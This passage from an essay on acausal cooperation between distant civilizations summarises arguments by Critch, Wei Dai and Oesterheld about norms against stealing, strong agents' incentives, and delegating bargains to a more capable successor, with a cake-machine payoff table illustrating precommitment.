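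Critch expects that morality will eventually make no special exception for stealing from civilizations that one can never affect. Another reader asked whether anything selects for this among civilizations that survive and grow. This is a serious problem for A and B, because Critch's first step relies on the damage that stealing does to a system whose parts interact. If A ignores B's goals, A's ability to survive doesn't change, so there is no obvious pressure on civilizations to adopt a norm against doing so.

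Wei Dai doubted that stealing would matter to every civilization. When he uses AI agents to write software, he routinely shuts some of them down and takes back their resources. A civilization might work the same way, with countless agents serving one central intelligence. Such a civilization might think that asking permission wastes resources, or never consider stealing a moral question. He was therefore sceptical that norms hold across all scales and populations, as Critch suggests they do. Another reader was unsure whether most civilizations deliberately look for improvements that benefit everyone or just stumble on customs that work well enough.

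The choice of population is also unsettled. One reader noted that if each being counts in proportion to the resources it controls, bacteria might deserve more weight, as might single agents that have consumed their home planets. Critch proposes starting with any reasonable mix of minds, averaging the mixes those minds would choose, and repeating the process. He guesses that "stealing is bad" would win at each stage. A reader worried that the process might end with minds that consider only themselves.

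Strong agents may have the least reason to join an agreement. The reviewer pointed out that the usual reason to be nice, that others will be nice in return, matters less to an agent with little to fear. It is also unclear who counts as "others". Humans may not be advanced enough to count, or they may already be defectors because of how they treat animals.

Oesterheld's line of players has the same weakness. If the players know their positions in the line, the first player knows that nobody can help them, so they keep the $2. The second expects this and does the same, and so on down the line. If stronger civilizations can help weaker ones but not the reverse, the strongest is in the first player's position.

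Critch answers that beings would want a kind of insurance in case they became powerless. This would explain why a strong civilization might have made a commitment while it was weak or unsure of its strength. The argument is less convincing for a civilization that already knows it has no rivals. Critch is less sure of this norm than of the one against stealing, and doesn't know how widely civilizations follow it.

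### Leaving the terms to a successor

A might leave the terms for someone more capable to work out. Oesterheld suggests that one of the most important things people can do may be to make sure that their smarter descendants cooperate in this way and that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. The descendants would be better at finding out what others in the universe want and how to help them.

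A successor as capable as B might also be able to judge B's intentions with the 71 percent accuracy A needs, which A may be unable to reach itself. But A must then forecast several things about the successor, starting with whether it shares A's goals, since a skilled negotiator with other goals would get a good deal for itself. A proof could provide some assurance that it does, though the known methods for such proofs are limited.

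A must also forecast that the successor will keep to a bargain after learning more. Oesterheld describes two agents who will share control of a cake machine. Agent 1 values strawberry cake at 2 and vanilla at 1, and agent 2 has the opposite preference. Tomorrow they will learn which flavour the machine makes. Each can then send one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other. They reason identically but can't communicate. If both flavours are equally likely, agent 1 can expect:

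| Policy that both follow | If strawberry | If vanilla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Send it to the other agent | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Send it to whoever likes that flavour more | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

The last policy is best for both agents today. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing by keeping to it and will be tempted to drop it. If both agents can foresee this, neither can count on the policy. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit before they learn the flavour, and that information can harm an agent that hasn't committed.

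A more capable successor will learn many such facts. It may discover which goals are common, what resources each side has, or that it is the strongest civilization within reach. It may even find out whether B cooperated. An evidential decision theorist would then have no reason to do its own part, just as the hitchhiker has no reason to pay after reaching town.

A can't solve this by telling the successor never to accept less than it would get without a deal. Under that rule, the successor would refuse to give up the vanilla cake, and A would lose the policy with the highest average. A has to let the successor take some losses in return for what it would have gained had things turned out differently. If the successor later gives B a lot and gets nothing back, A can't tell from the result whether the successor kept a good bargain or made a bad one.
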